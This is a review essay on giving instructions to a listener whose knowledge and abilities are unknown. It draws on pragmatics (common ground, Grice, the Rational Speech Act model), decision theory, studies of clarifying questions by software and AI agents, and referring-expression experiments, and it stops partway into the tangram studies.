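# Giving instructions to a listener whose abilities the speaker does not know

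## The problem and the ideas needed to study it

Anyone who gives an instruction has to decide how much of it to spell out. The right amount of detail depends on what the listener knows and can do, so the decision is easy with a familiar partner and hard with a stranger, about whom the speaker has little evidence. Nearly every instruction leaves something out, and the listener has to decide whether to guess, ask, or go ahead on an assumption and tell the speaker what it was. Linguists, philosophers and psychologists have studied these decisions for decades. Computer scientists took them up more recently, as people began to hand work to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps instead of only replying in text.

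Suppose the manager of a small veterinary practice is going away for a week, and an agency is sending someone to cover the front desk. The two will never meet, so the manager leaves a page of instructions. One line reads "Cash up at six and send the sheet to accounts." This is useless to someone in a first office job who doesn't know that cashing up means counting the till and checking the total against the day's sales. The manager could write out the whole procedure instead. But if the agency sends someone who has cashed up every working day for ten years, that person will skim three pages of familiar material and may well miss the one thing no outsider could know, that this practice's card terminal shuts itself down at half past five.

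Either note can fail, and on Friday the manager has no way to tell which failure is coming.

### What the speaker does not know

The manager doesn't fully know the worker's knowledge, meaning the facts and words the worker has, or the worker's ability, meaning what the worker can carry out once the instruction is clear. The psychologist Herbert Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, gives an example that includes both. Tennis partners have to assume that they share the rules and also the ability to serve and volley. More words can close a gap in knowledge but do much less for a gap in ability. A note can tell the worker that the 25-kilo sacks of dog food go on the top shelf, but if the worker can't lift them, rewording the note won't help. The manager would have to change the job or divide it into parts the worker can manage.

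The manager also doesn't know whether the worker will ask when stuck. If the worker were certain to call, a short note would be enough, because they would ask for whatever was missing. Some people call at the first doubt, while others would rather guess than look slow. Skill doesn't reliably predict who will call. A very capable receptionist may know nothing about the practice and still never call to ask.

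Most experiments vary only what the listener knows. In the standard laboratory task, a director describes an object and a matcher picks it out. The experimenters change what the matcher has seen or heard beforehand, but every matcher is physically able to pick up the object. Tests of AI agents sometimes hold ability fixed on purpose. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from office, coding and tool-use tasks, using only tasks on which agents had already shown some competence with the full instructions. A later failure could then be attributed to the missing detail rather than a lack of skill. Holding ability fixed is sound method, but it means the research helps a speaker who is unsure what the listener knows much more than one who is unsure what the listener can do.

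### Common ground, and how much of it a stranger shares

Common ground is what two people both know or assume, and each knows that the other does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the second condition with an example in which Betty writes to two friends that she will be in town tomorrow. If she emails them separately, both know about her visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she sends one email to both, her visit is common ground between them.

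A speaker can also be wrong about the common ground. In *Common Ground*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2002) holds that, in the simplest case, a speaker presupposes what they believe the participants mutually believe, and that participants may differ about what that is. A manager who writes "cash up" without explanation presupposes that the reader shares the phrase, which may or may not be true depending on who turns up on Monday.

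Taken literally, the definition leads to a regress. Each person must know the thing, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that they know it, and so on. Clark counts 30 separate propositions for two people after only four rounds, and over 11,000 for a group of ten. Nobody checks a list like that. In 1981 Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, remarked that anything past the fourth step "can be obliterated by one glass of decent sherry". They argued that people look instead for a single piece of evidence from which the whole series would follow, and they sorted that evidence into three main bases:

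- Shared community. Two people who both recognise that they are vets can each assume whatever every vet knows.
- Shared surroundings. Two people sit with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it.
- Earlier talk. Someone mentions having bought a candle, and from then on both of them can speak of "the candle".

The bases also combine. After someone mentions a candle, either person can refer to "the wick", because everybody knows that candles have wicks.

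The bases differ in how much a speaker has to assume beyond the evidence. When the candle is in plain view, the speaker need only assume that the other person is paying attention and is rational. When the evidence comes from talk, the speaker must also assume that the listener understood and, later, remembers. Relying on community membership involves different assumptions, namely that both people recognise each other as members and that everyone in the community knows the fact in question. In Clark and Marshall's account, the weaker the evidence, the stronger the assumptions a speaker must make to reach the same conclusion.

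The manager and the temporary worker have no earlier talk to draw on except what the note itself builds up (after introducing a grey cabinet in line three, the manager can write "the cabinet" in line eight). They are never at the desk together, so they share surroundings only in a weaker sense, but the manager can count on the worker seeing the same desk on Monday and finding the cabinet beside it. Community is the only basis that remains in full, and it depends on the least certain assumptions. The manager can rely on English and on what any adult in the country knows, and on a good deal more if the agency supplies only veterinary receptionists. Face to face, people can quickly find out such things by asking, but the writer of a note can't. Clark describes a visitor to London who stops a passer-by with "Are you from around here?" before asking the way to the British Museum.

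An instruction can add to common ground as well as draw on it. In Stalnaker's example, Alice says she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may not have known that she has a sister, but he accepts this without objection. In the same way, a worker told to "use the franking machine in the back room" learns that there is a franking machine, but not how to use it. A speaker can therefore easily supply missing facts this way, but generally not missing abilities.

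Clark argues that a chatbot has no biography to share and belongs to no community except ones like "English speakers", so a nuclear physicist has to wonder whether it can discuss quarks as a colleague would. Today's models can discuss quarks, but a speaker can infer less from this than from the same ability in a person. A person who talks fluently about quarks has almost certainly studied physics, so the speaker can assume the rest of a physicist's training. A chatbot's general knowledge isn't grouped by community in this way, so one good answer is weaker evidence about the next.

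### Fitting words to a listener and checking that they worked

Audience design means fitting what one says to what one believes about the particular listener. *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982) describes it as a general property of utterances and adds that listeners count on it. In an experiment the paper reports, a researcher approached students at Stanford with a photograph of President Reagan standing next to his budget director, David Stockman. When he said "You know who this man is, don't you?", students answered that it was Reagan. When he asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", only two of 20 took him to mean Reagan. Only the wording indicated which man he meant, and the students worked it out from what he seemed to expect them to know.

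The same reasoning can mislead the reader of a note. A worker who believes that the manager wrote with them in mind will assume that any detail left out doesn't matter. If the manager didn't specify an envelope, the worker will conclude that any envelope will do. That conclusion is justified only if the manager pictured the right reader.

A partner model is a speaker's set of beliefs about what the listener, human or machine, knows and can do. Research on voice assistants uses a slightly narrower definition, which *Cross-Cultural Validation of Partner Models for Voice User Interfaces* (2024) quotes as "an interlocutor's cognitive representation of beliefs about their dialogue partner's communicative ability". Researchers have mostly inferred partner models from the way people talk, which can lead to circular reasoning. For example, a researcher may conclude that a user has a low opinion of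 a machine because the user speaks to it in short, plain words, then use that low opinion to explain the short words. *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023) tries to measure the beliefs directly, with 18 rating items in three groups: competence and dependability in communication, human-likeness, and flexibility. All the items concern the machine as a conversation partner, so a user could rate it highly on every one without knowing whether it can do a particular task, such as reconciling a till.

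Grounding is how partners establish that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide it into two phases: the speaker presents something, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of understanding, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a sensible next move. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She echoes the last words as a question, and he confirms them before she answers. On their account, he had not succeeded in asking her anything until that point.

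People aim for understanding that is "sufficient for current purposes", never for perfect understanding. How much is sufficient depends on the purpose. A caller who wants a telephone number needs every digit, while the gist is enough for most other talk. Two partners can also have different standards. Clark and Brennan imagine a father explaining a machine to his five-year-old, who is satisfied long before the father is.

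A written note allows hardly any of this. Clark and Brennan compare media by eight properties. Face-to-face conversation has six of them, including that the partners see and hear each other and that words arrive as the speaker produces them. Letters have only the other two: the writer can revise before sending, and the reader can reread. The writer therefore has to do all the checking mentally, against the partner model.

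Repair is any move, by speaker or listener, that fixes a problem of hearing or understanding. Albert and de Ruiter (2018), in *Repair*, also include detecting such problems. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, the sociologists who first mapped the subject, avoided the word "correction" in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* because people often rework a phrase that had no error in it, and often let real errors pass. They also distinguished the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it. For example, a listener's "Huh?" starts a repair that the speaker usually finishes. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, found listeners starting repairs in all 12 languages they sampled. The temporary worker can start a repair too, but needs someone at the other end of the phone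 to finish it.

### Why the maxim of quantity does not settle the matter

The best-known advice on how much to say is the maxim of quantity, from the philosopher H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice tells speakers to give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires at that point, and adds, "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required." He compares this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

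The comparison works because both people can find out that four are needed. The amount of information the manager's note needs, however, depends on who reads it. Suppose an experienced receptionist needs two pieces of information and a beginner needs twelve. A note with two breaks the first half of the maxim if the beginner reads it, and a note with twelve breaks the second half if the experienced receptionist does. A note with seven is wrong for both. The manager can reduce the problem by putting the two local facts at the top and the basics underneath, but this only helps a reader who can judge where to stop.

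One way out is to drop the second half, which Grice himself doubted. Saying too much might only waste time, in which case anyone instructing a stranger should write everything down. But he also recognized that surplus detail can raise side issues and that readers may look for a point in it. A paragraph on how to count coins might make an experienced receptionist wonder whether money has been going missing. Language models have had trouble with surplus detail too, for a different reason. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models followed the requirements in a prompt less accurately as the number of requirements grew, with drops of up to 19%. Those models are now old, so the size of the drop is probably out of date.

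Clark and Brennan object to the maxim on other grounds. They argue that it assumes a speaker who composes a finished utterance alone, when real speakers often know too little about their partner to do so. In their example, a person describes an abstract figure as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with the rising tone of a question, offering a trial version that the partner can accept or help correct. On this view, people try to keep the combined effort of both partners low, and a rough first attempt followed by a quick correction often takes the least effort. This answer works well for conversation, but it does not help the manager on Friday evening, who needs to know how likely each kind of reader is and how much harm each kind of failure would do. The maxim accounts for neither.

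### Underspecified, ambiguous and delegated

An underspecified instruction leaves open something that affects whether the result is what the speaker wanted. Such instructions are common. In an experiment described in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), people asked to pass on a fully specified instruction through a chat window conveyed all of it only 34% of the time.

Pu and colleagues distinguish ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. A request is ambiguous if it has several valid readings, each of which leads to a complete answer, and underspecified if it lacks information without which nobody can do the task. "Send the sheet to accounts" is ambiguous if the practice and its parent company each have an accounts department, and underspecified if the worker has no address for either. The distinction is not always clear. One of their examples of missing information is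 "List top customers", which doesn't specify whether "top" means revenue or number of orders, and that looks a lot like two valid readings. The practical result is often the same for the listener, because either fault can justify a clarifying question, a request for information needed to carry out the instruction as the speaker meant it.

Delegation is the difficult case because it can use the same words as an underspecified instruction. "Get some biscuits in for the waiting room" deliberately leaves the brand to the listener if the manager would be happy with any, and a question about it wastes time. But if a regular client brings a child with a nut allergy, the same sentence is dangerously underspecified. The difference is the range of results the speaker would accept, which the listener can't tell from the words alone. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about developers who write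 prompts. Developers may leave out a requirement because they don't care about it, but it is at least as likely that they never noticed it was missing.

Sometimes an instruction still seems complete after part of it is left out. If "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" loses its last five words, the rest is still a clear instruction, but for a different task, and even a careful listener would have no reason to ask about it. Pu and colleagues had to filter out 18 such cases from the 233 altered instructions they generated from one set of office tasks.

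### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models show what a speaker or listener should do, given assumptions about their beliefs and the downsides of each choice, but not whether people behave that way. Laboratory experiments on people can test this, because the experimenter controls what the listener knows and can trace a change in the speaker's words to it. However, the tasks in these experiments are small and have little at stake.

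Studies of people talking to machines can change what speakers believe about a partner while keeping the partner's behaviour the same, so they isolate the effect of those beliefs better than most studies of human pairs. But these studies are old, and users' expectations of a voice assistant from ten years ago may not apply to an agent that writes software. In tests of AI agents given incomplete tasks, the researchers usually know what is missing because they removed it, so they can count how often an agent notices and measure whether asking helps. The user who answers is often another language model. Pu and colleagues instructed theirs to reply only to questions about the removed details, whereas real users are not told which details are missing. Attempts to train agents to ask questions show whether their behaviour can change, but the results depend on which questions the trainers chose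 to reward.

Records of real use come from actual users with something at stake. They contain what the user typed and what the agent did next, but seldom what the user had in mind.

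## Formal models of how much to say and when to ask

Decision theory takes account of the two things Grice's maxim leaves out, the odds of each kind of reader and the harm of a failure. The speaker lists the types of listener who might turn up, with a probability for each, and estimates the chance that each type would carry out each possible instruction correctly. Words cost something to write and read, and failure costs something too. The best instruction is the one with the lowest expected cost:

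$$\text{expected cost}(u) = C(u) + F\sum_t P(t)\,[1-\text{success}(u,t)]$$

Here $u$ is an instruction, $C(u)$ the cost of its length, $t$ a type of listener and $F$ the cost of a failure.

### A short note or a long one

Suppose the agency has two types of receptionist: experts, who have cashed up for years, and novices, who never have. The manager can write a short note, "Cash up at six and send the sheet to accounts," or a long one that spells out the procedure. The short note takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 95% of the time with an expert, but only 30% with a novice. The long note takes 4 units and succeeds 95% of the time with an expert and 85% with a novice. A failure adds 20 units, because somebody in accounts has to reconstruct the day's takings. These numbers are illustrative, and a unit could be a couple of minutes of someone's time.

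| | Cost with an expert | Cost with a novice |
|---|---|---|
| Short note | 1 + 5% of 20 = 2 | 1 + 70% of 20 = 15 |
| Long note | 4 + 5% of 20 = 5 | 4 + 15% of 20 = 7 |

If $p$ is the chance of an expert, the short note costs $15-13p$ on average and the long one $7-2p$. The two are equal at $p = 8/11$, so the manager should write the long note whenever the chance of an expert is below about 73%. The threshold is this high because the wrong note adds 8 to the cost with a novice but only 3 with an expert.

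The threshold depends heavily on the penalty for failure. If the penalty is 100, the manager needs to be about 95% sure that the reader is an expert before writing the short note. If it is less than about 5.5, the short note is better even when the reader is certainly a novice. The example also favors the long note by assuming that experts read all of it. If experts skim it and their success rate with it falls to 85%, the threshold drops to about 62%.

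A simpler policy is to write for the weakest possible reader, however unlikely that reader is. In some experiments, speakers have done roughly this. The manager would always choose the long note, because its worst case is 7 and the short note's is 15. When the chance of an expert is 90%, the long note averages 5.2, which is worse than the short note's 3.3. The policy is easier to defend when the speaker has no idea of the odds, or when many people read the same instruction and one failure spoils the result. Suppose ten branches get the same note and head office can't close its books until all ten sheets arrive. With 90% experts, all ten succeed 29% of the time with the short note and 54% with the long one. If a delay is serious enough, the long note is the better choice even though nearly all its readers are experts.

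The manager could also phone the agency to find out who is coming. At even odds, knowing the type in advance cuts the average cost from 6 to 4.5, so the call is worth making if it costs less than 1.5. The call is worth most, about 2.2, when the chance of an expert is at the 73% threshold, and very little when the manager is nearly certain. Clark's visitor to London asks "Are you from around here?" to get the same kind of information.

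### The Rational Speech Act model

Linguists and psychologists often write the speaker's choice in another notation, the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out as three layers of reasoning. At the bottom is a literal listener, $L_0$, who takes words at face value:

$$P_{L_0}(s\mid u)\propto P(s)\cdot[\![u]\!](s)$$

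The state $s$ is what the speaker wants to convey, and $[\![u]\!](s)$ is 1 if the utterance is true of it and 0 if not. Above that is a speaker, $S_1$, who weighs how well the literal listener would recover the state against the cost of the words:

$$P_{S_1}(u\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s\mid u)-C(u)]\big)$$

At the top is a pragmatic listener, $L_1$, who works backwards from what such a speaker would have said:

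$$P_{L_1}(s\mid u)\propto P(s)\cdot P_{S_1}(u\mid s)$$

In their example, the speaker may use only one word to pick out one of three shapes: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. A literal listener who hears "blue" considers the two blue shapes equally likely. If $\alpha$ is 1 and all words are equally costly, a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" twice as often as "blue", because "circle" fits no other shape. No single word fits only the blue square, so a speaker who means it says "blue" half the time and "square" the other half. A pragmatic listener takes these choices into account and, on hearing "blue", assigns 60% probability to the blue square and 40% to the blue circle, because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

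The bracketed part of the speaker's equation is the manager's trade-off between being understood and being brief. But the basic model has one literal listener, and the speaker knows what that listener takes every word to mean. With a stranger, the speaker has to average over types:

$$U(u;s)=\sum_t P(t)\,\log P_{L_t}(s\mid u)-C(u)$$

Unlike the manager's calculation, RSA has no separate penalty for failure. It scores each chance of success by its logarithm, so raising a novice's chance from 30% to 85% adds about 1.04 to the score. An RSA speaker will switch notes at the same 73% if the penalty per unit of length is about 0.095, and at a different point if the modeller chooses another penalty. The modeller can therefore represent higher stakes only by lowering the penalty on length.

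Averaging logarithms also makes the speaker plan, in effect, for the weakest listener. The logarithm of a chance of success falls without limit as the chance approaches zero, so the speaker will never use an instruction that is hopeless for even one listener in ten thousand. A modeller can avoid this by averaging the chances first and then taking the logarithm, but must then justify why that is the right description of a speaker.

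RSA also allows for imperfect speakers, through a parameter $\alpha$ that sets how strictly the speaker picks the better option. With the manager's expected costs as the utilities and even odds, a speaker with $\alpha$ at 1 writes the long note 92% of the time, and one with $\alpha$ at 0.2 writes it 62% of the time. A speaker who sometimes writes the wrong note may therefore have the odds right but choose a bit carelessly, so it is hard to infer a speaker's beliefs from a single choice.

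Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, model the imagined listener as a set of beliefs about a particular partner's identity, general knowledge, and what they call fidelity, which is how reliably the partner connects words with meanings. A speaker who wants a cup can say "the cup" or "the red cup on the table", and each added descriptor gives a low-fidelity partner another chance to understand. In their computed example, the best number of descriptors rises as fidelity falls, until fidelity is so low that another descriptor adds almost nothing and the shortest utterance is best again.

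The same reversal can occur in the manager's problem. Suppose a third type of worker has no login for the till software, and the long note raises this worker's chance of success from 5% to 15%. The long note then reduces the expected loss from failure by 2, but its extra words add a loss of 3. Neither note helps this worker much, so the manager may as well write the short one or, better, get the worker a login.

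Wu and Cai give each belief about the partner a single value, so their speaker treats the listener as known. *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023) makes a similar assumption. Its speaker program describes photographs to listener programs, each trained on one kind of scene, such as food or vehicles. The researchers told the speaker program which type of listener it had, information the manager would have to phone the agency for. A listener picks the right photograph out of six 83% of the time for familiar scenes and 19% of the time for unfamiliar ones, which is barely better than chance. The speaker program tests a planned description on a simulation of the listener and changes it if the simulated listener would pick the wrong photograph, which raised the success rate.

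### Counting on the listener to ask

Now suppose that a novice who gets the short note and notices something missing calls the manager instead of going ahead without help. The call costs 2, and the novice then succeeds 85% of the time. The short note's cost with that novice falls to 6 (1 for the note, 2 for the call and 3 for the remaining risk of failure), which is less than the long note's 7.

If the listener is equally likely to be an expert or a novice, the long note still costs 6 on average. The short note costs 4 if novices always notice the gap and 8.5 if they never do. If they notice it a fraction $q$ of the time, the short note costs $8.5-4.5q$, so it is better than the long note on average only when $q$ is above about 56%. Above about 89%, the short note is better for experts and novices alike, because explaining by phone then costs less on average than writing the explanation out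 for everyone.

A novice who notices the gap must also call the manager. If 80% of novices notice it but only 65% of those call, the manager hears from 52% of novices, and the long note is again the better choice. Clark and Brennan's advice to make a rough first attempt and let the partner correct it also depends on how often listeners signal a gap. In face-to-face talk that rate is usually high, since a puzzled look is enough.

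Whether to ask is the listener's own decision under uncertainty. Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked it out for software that offers help, where either the user or the program may take the next step. His program, LookOut, read a user's email as it was opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to put a meeting in the calendar. It used a text classifier that the developers had first trained on about 1,000 messages. LookOut could then do nothing, go ahead and draft the appointment, or ask. The expected utility of going ahead is

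$$EU(\text{act})=p\,u(\text{act},G)+(1-p)\,u(\text{act},\neg G)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the user has the goal $G$, and $u$ is the value of each outcome. The equations for doing nothing and for asking have the same form.

Each equation gives a straight line when plotted against $p$. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted calendar window, and if the user does want a meeting, it only delays the window slightly. The line for asking therefore tends to lie between the lines for acting and doing nothing when $p$ is near 0 or 1, and above both in the middle. LookOut used the two resulting thresholds to decide what to do. It did nothing when $p$ was below the lower one, acted when $p$ was above the upper one, and asked in between. The thresholds shift with circumstances. An unwanted window does more harm to someone deep in other work, so the program should need more certainty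 before it acts, while a user in a hurry loses more when the program does nothing.

A receptionist who has been told to cash up can't usually do nothing, which leaves asking or going ahead. The listener should ask when the expected gain exceeds the cost of interrupting:

$$(\text{success after asking}-\text{success without asking})\times F > \text{cost of asking}$$

The novice with the short note gains 55% of 20, or 11, by calling, and the penalty for the call is 2, so the novice should call. So should anyone whose chance of getting it right alone is below 75%. If the manager is on a plane and the penalty for reaching them is 12, the novice does better to guess. A worker who fears looking slow may also guess, because they treat the penalty as 12 even though the practice would be better off if they asked. Researchers have since trained AI agents to use this kind of calculation to decide whether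 to ask a question.

Horvitz also recommended "doing less" when a program is uncertain, provided it does that correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, a worker can go ahead and state the assumption, for example "I counted the float as part of the takings." This might turn a failure with a loss of 20 into a correction with a loss of 5. If so, a worker with only a 30% chance of being right has an expected loss of 3.5 from going ahead, compared with 5 from calling first (2 for the call and 3 for the remaining risk). However, this requires somebody to read the message while the mistake is still easy to fix.

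Horvitz gives little evidence for this. He collected data from several users on how long they looked at a message before they wanted the calendar, and found that the delay grew with the length of the message, then levelled off. He didn't test whether people scheduled meetings any better with LookOut than without it. The reasoning behind the thresholds doesn't depend on such a test, but one is needed to support the claim that a program can estimate the inputs well enough for users to welcome its help.

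A bigger problem is that the rule relies on the listener's own confidence, which may be misplaced. Suppose a novice is 95% sure that "cash up" means carrying the cash upstairs to the office. A perfect answer from the manager could add only five percentage points, worth 1, and the rule subtracts 2 for the call, so the novice shouldn't call. The arithmetic is correct, but nothing in the rule would reveal that the 95% is wrong. Reducing the 2 would help only if it fell below 1, and then the novice would be calling about nearly every line of the note. LookOut avoided the problem because Horvitz had decided in advance what it had to estimate, namely whether the user wanted to schedule something, whereas an open-ended instruction doesn't come with a list of what the listener should be unsure about.

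### What an omission means

A listener can notice the gap and still not know what it means. In the note, the manager doesn't say whether to email the sheet or post it. The manager may think this is obvious because everyone emails it, may not mind which the listener does, or may never have realized there was a choice.

The pragmatic listener in RSA learns from what the speaker could have said and didn't. The worker reading the note can therefore rule out a manager who wanted email, had thought about it, and doubted that the worker would know, because that manager would have written "email". In the three other states of mind, the manager would have left it out. Suppose the worker starts by giving "obvious" 40%, "I don't mind" 30%, "I didn't think of it" 10%, and the manager who would have written "email" 20%. After reading the note, the worker should give the first three 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%.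 Their proportions relative to each other haven't changed, so the worker can't tell from the omission alone which of the three is true.

Any information that tells them apart has to come from elsewhere, starting with what the worker already believed. Scontras and colleagues point out that prior beliefs can override the pragmatic inference even in the case of the three shapes. If the listener initially favors the blue circle over the blue square by odds of more than three to two, they will conclude that "blue" most likely means the circle.

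Listeners' beliefs about the speaker also affect how they interpret what is said. In one experiment that Wu and Cai review, participants explained why someone who had looked in a refrigerator said "there are bananas and apples" and left out the pears. They attributed the omission to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often when the speaker was not a native speaker of the language. In another, people who heard "pick up the tall cup" ordinarily inferred that there was also a short cup. They showed no sign of that inference when the experimenters had described the speaker as having an impairment affecting language and social behaviour and the speaker also misnamed things. In both cases, listeners read less intention into the wording when they doubted that the speaker had chosen it carefully. By the same logic, a worker who knows that the manager wrote the note in ten minutes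 before leaving for the airport should give more weight to the possibility that the manager left something out because they didn't think of it.

The right response depends on why the manager didn't specify a method. If the method is obvious to insiders, the worker can look in the sent folder to see how last week's sheet was sent. If the manager doesn't mind, any method will do. If the manager didn't think of it, the worker needs to ask or state an assumption. The serious mistake is to treat an oversight as permission, especially when the choice is hard to reverse. Checking the sent folder first takes little time and will often make the question unnecessary.

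### Estimating what an unknown reader knows

The manager's calculation takes the chances of success as given, but someone has to supply them. Kutlak, van Deemter and Mellish (2016), in *Production of Referring Expressions for an Unknown Audience*, tried to estimate them from public data. They note that an earlier model had attached probabilities to what a hearer might know or see, but that it was unclear where those probabilities should come from. Their task was to describe a famous person so that a stranger could guess the name. They first collected 215 descriptions from 29 people. The writers chose facts that many people know, chose facts that are true of few people, and often added more facts than necessary. One description of Ernest Hemingway named three of his novels, any one of which would have identified him.

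The model has a heuristic for each habit. The knowledge heuristic estimates how widely people know a fact by counting the web pages that mention both the fact and the person's name. In a pilot, 827,000 pages mentioned both Einstein and the fact that he was a physicist, and 81% of respondents knew it was true. Only 652 pages mentioned his professorship in Prague, and 30% said it was true. In the main test, with 61 fluent English speakers, the ranking by page count correlated at 0.73 with the share of people who said yes to each true statement. Kutlak and colleagues compare this with an earlier study in which people's estimates of what others know correlated at 0.67 with what others actually knew, though the two studies used different measures of correlation. Some of the yeses were probably guesses, since 27% of respondents agreed that Hemingway was British.

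If the model selected properties only for being well known, it would describe everyone as "a person". The unexpectedness heuristic therefore gives higher scores to rare properties, using DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Being a scientist scores 89 and being an astronaut scores 430. This heuristic is the weakest part of the model. The researchers tried more than 30 existing measures of how interesting a fact is and found none that reliably matched people's ratings, so they devised their own formula, which worked well when combined with the knowledge heuristic.

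The program then puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, combines them, and ranks the facts. It adds facts from the top of the ranking until another fact makes little difference to the number of matching web pages. Its descriptions averaged about 3.4 facts, close to the 3.3 that people had used.

In the test, 60 American readers each saw 25 descriptions and tried to name the person described. The descriptions covered 100 famous people and came from five sources. One was the Incremental Algorithm, a standard program that goes through attributes in a fixed order, keeps each one that rules out another candidate, and stops when only one candidate remains. In practice it treats the reader as knowing everything in the database. Excluding answers from readers who didn't know the person or had the name on the tip of their tongue, 26% of answers were correct with the Incremental Algorithm. The new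 model scored 41% when it always used three facts and 47% with the termination heuristic, a difference that could be chance. Short descriptions from DBpedia scored 29%, and descriptions by a student who could look people up online scored 82%.

Estimating the reader's knowledge helped a lot, but a person still did far better. Readers' most common complaint about the full model's descriptions was that they hadn't known the facts (94 of 299 answers). The student's descriptions drew that complaint 33 times. Only 10 answers blamed the full model's descriptions for being too general. So the program was giving about enough information, but it was still picking facts that too few people knew. Some descriptions also gave the answer away, for example by naming a relative. With the people described that way removed, the full model scored 42% and was still reliably ahead of the Incremental Algorithm,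 but the three-fact version no longer was.

The manager could use a version of the knowledge heuristic, say by checking how often job adverts for receptionists mention cashing up. But a reader who knows any one of the facts in a description of a person may get the name, so adding facts helps. A procedure usually requires the reader to understand every step, so adding steps can make failure more likely. In the Hemingway data, 64% of people said yes when asked about his Nobel Prize and 55% when asked about his having written *For Whom the Bell Tolls*. If those answers were independent (they surely aren't), 83% of readers would know at least one of the two facts. On the same assumption, if two steps of a procedure were understood at those rates, only 35% of readers would understand both. The model also ignores how serious a failure would be, so it would give a description of the same length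 for a party game as for identifying a patient.

### Learning about the listener while giving instructions

When the listener can reply, the speaker can learn what that listener knows instead of relying on averages. Janarthanam and Lemon (2010), in *Learning to Adapt to Unknown Users*, built a spoken dialogue system that talks people through setting up a home broadband connection and learns during the conversation which technical terms they know. The system can refer to each of the task's 13 objects with jargon ("broadband filter") or a description ("small white box").

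For each of 13 jargon terms, the system records whether the user knows it as "yes", "no" or "not sure". Every entry starts at "not sure". It changes to "no" if the user asks what the term means, and to "yes" if the user responds appropriately to an instruction that uses it. Using a jargon term therefore also shows whether the user knows it. A description is safe, because the system assumes that everyone understands descriptions, but it leaves the entry unchanged.

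With three values for each of 13 terms, there are about 1.6 million possible records, too many to write a rule for each. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out choices and repeats those that earn a higher score. They trained it on about 5,000 dialogues with simulated users, whose behaviour they modelled on recordings of 17 real sessions. Simulated novices knew one term, intermediates seven and experts all 13. The score was the share of references that suited the user's initial knowledge, with jargon for terms the user knew and descriptions for the rest. Without being told when to probe, the program learned to use some jargon early, observe the user's responses, and predict from their pattern which other terms the user knew. Knowledge of different terms is correlated, so someone who knows "broadband filter" probably knows "broadband cable".

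In tests on simulated users, including two types absent from its training, the learned policy chose suitably between jargon and descriptions 79.7% of the time. A policy that always started with jargon and kept track of which terms the user had asked about scored 74.5%. It gathered plenty of evidence but couldn't generalise from one term to another, and its dialogues took about a minute longer. Using descriptions for everyone scored 46.2%.

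Janarthanam and Lemon also trained a version on simulated users who always asked about a term they didn't know and never about one they did. This version scored only 69.7% on the more realistic users. The comparison favours the winner somewhat, because it was trained on the same simulation that produced the test users. Still, the result is consistent with the manager's arithmetic. If novices always ask, a listener who stays silent must be an expert. If novices ask 80% of the time, silence raises the chance that the listener is an expert from 50% to 83%, and if they ask 20% of the time, only to 56%. A speaker who has learned from listeners who always ask will therefore be too quick to treat other listeners' silence as a sign of expertise.

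In *Adaptive Referring Expression Generation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Janarthanam and Lemon (2010) then tested the learned policy on 36 university students using real cables. A hidden person interpreted what the students said, but the system chose its own words. About half the students got the learned policy, and the rest got the policy of starting with jargon. The learned policy chose suitable words 84.7% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the other policy, and the task took 7.0 minutes instead of 7.9. Students who used the learned policy made 99.8% of the connections correctly, compared with 84.7% for the others. They also found it easier to identify the objects, but the two groups gave similar ratings on the other seven questions about the system.

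This is good evidence that adapting to a stranger's vocabulary can improve the result as well as the conversation, at least compared with a fairly simple alternative. The researchers didn't compare it with a set of rules written by an experienced support worker. The scoring also penalizes describing a filter to an expert as heavily as confusing a novice with its name. The manager's example gives those errors weights of 3 and 8, and a program trained with those weights would presumably probe less and explain more.

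Probing took little time in this setting because a student who didn't recognise "broadband filter" could say so within seconds, and the system used the answer in the next instruction. A manager who tests a temporary worker with the words "cash up" may not find out whether the worker understood until the accounts department checks the figures days later. The same objects also kept coming up, so what the system learned early stayed useful. Everyone could push a plug into a socket once they knew which one, so the system never had to find out what its users could do.

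## Experiments in which speakers adjust to what a listener knows

Janarthanam and Lemon's program had to learn when to use jargon and when to use a description. People routinely make such choices without training, and psychologists have studied how they do it for decades. They usually record pairs of people doing the director and matcher task. Brennan, Kuhlen and Charoy note in *Discourse and Dialogue* that the partners look at objects and move them as they talk, which gives the experimenter physical evidence of what each one meant and understood.

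### Describing figures that have no names

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, adapted a task that Krauss and Glucksberg had devised in the 1960s. Two Stanford students sat on either side of a screen. Both had the same 12 cards, each showing a black figure made from the seven pieces of a tangram, a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had them in a random order. The director had to get the matcher to put the cards in the same order, and the two could talk as much as they liked. The experimenters then reshuffled both sets and the pair started again, for six rounds in all.

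Tangram figures have no standard names, so the partners begin with almost no common ground about what to call them. They develop any common ground they have by the sixth round while being tape-recorded.

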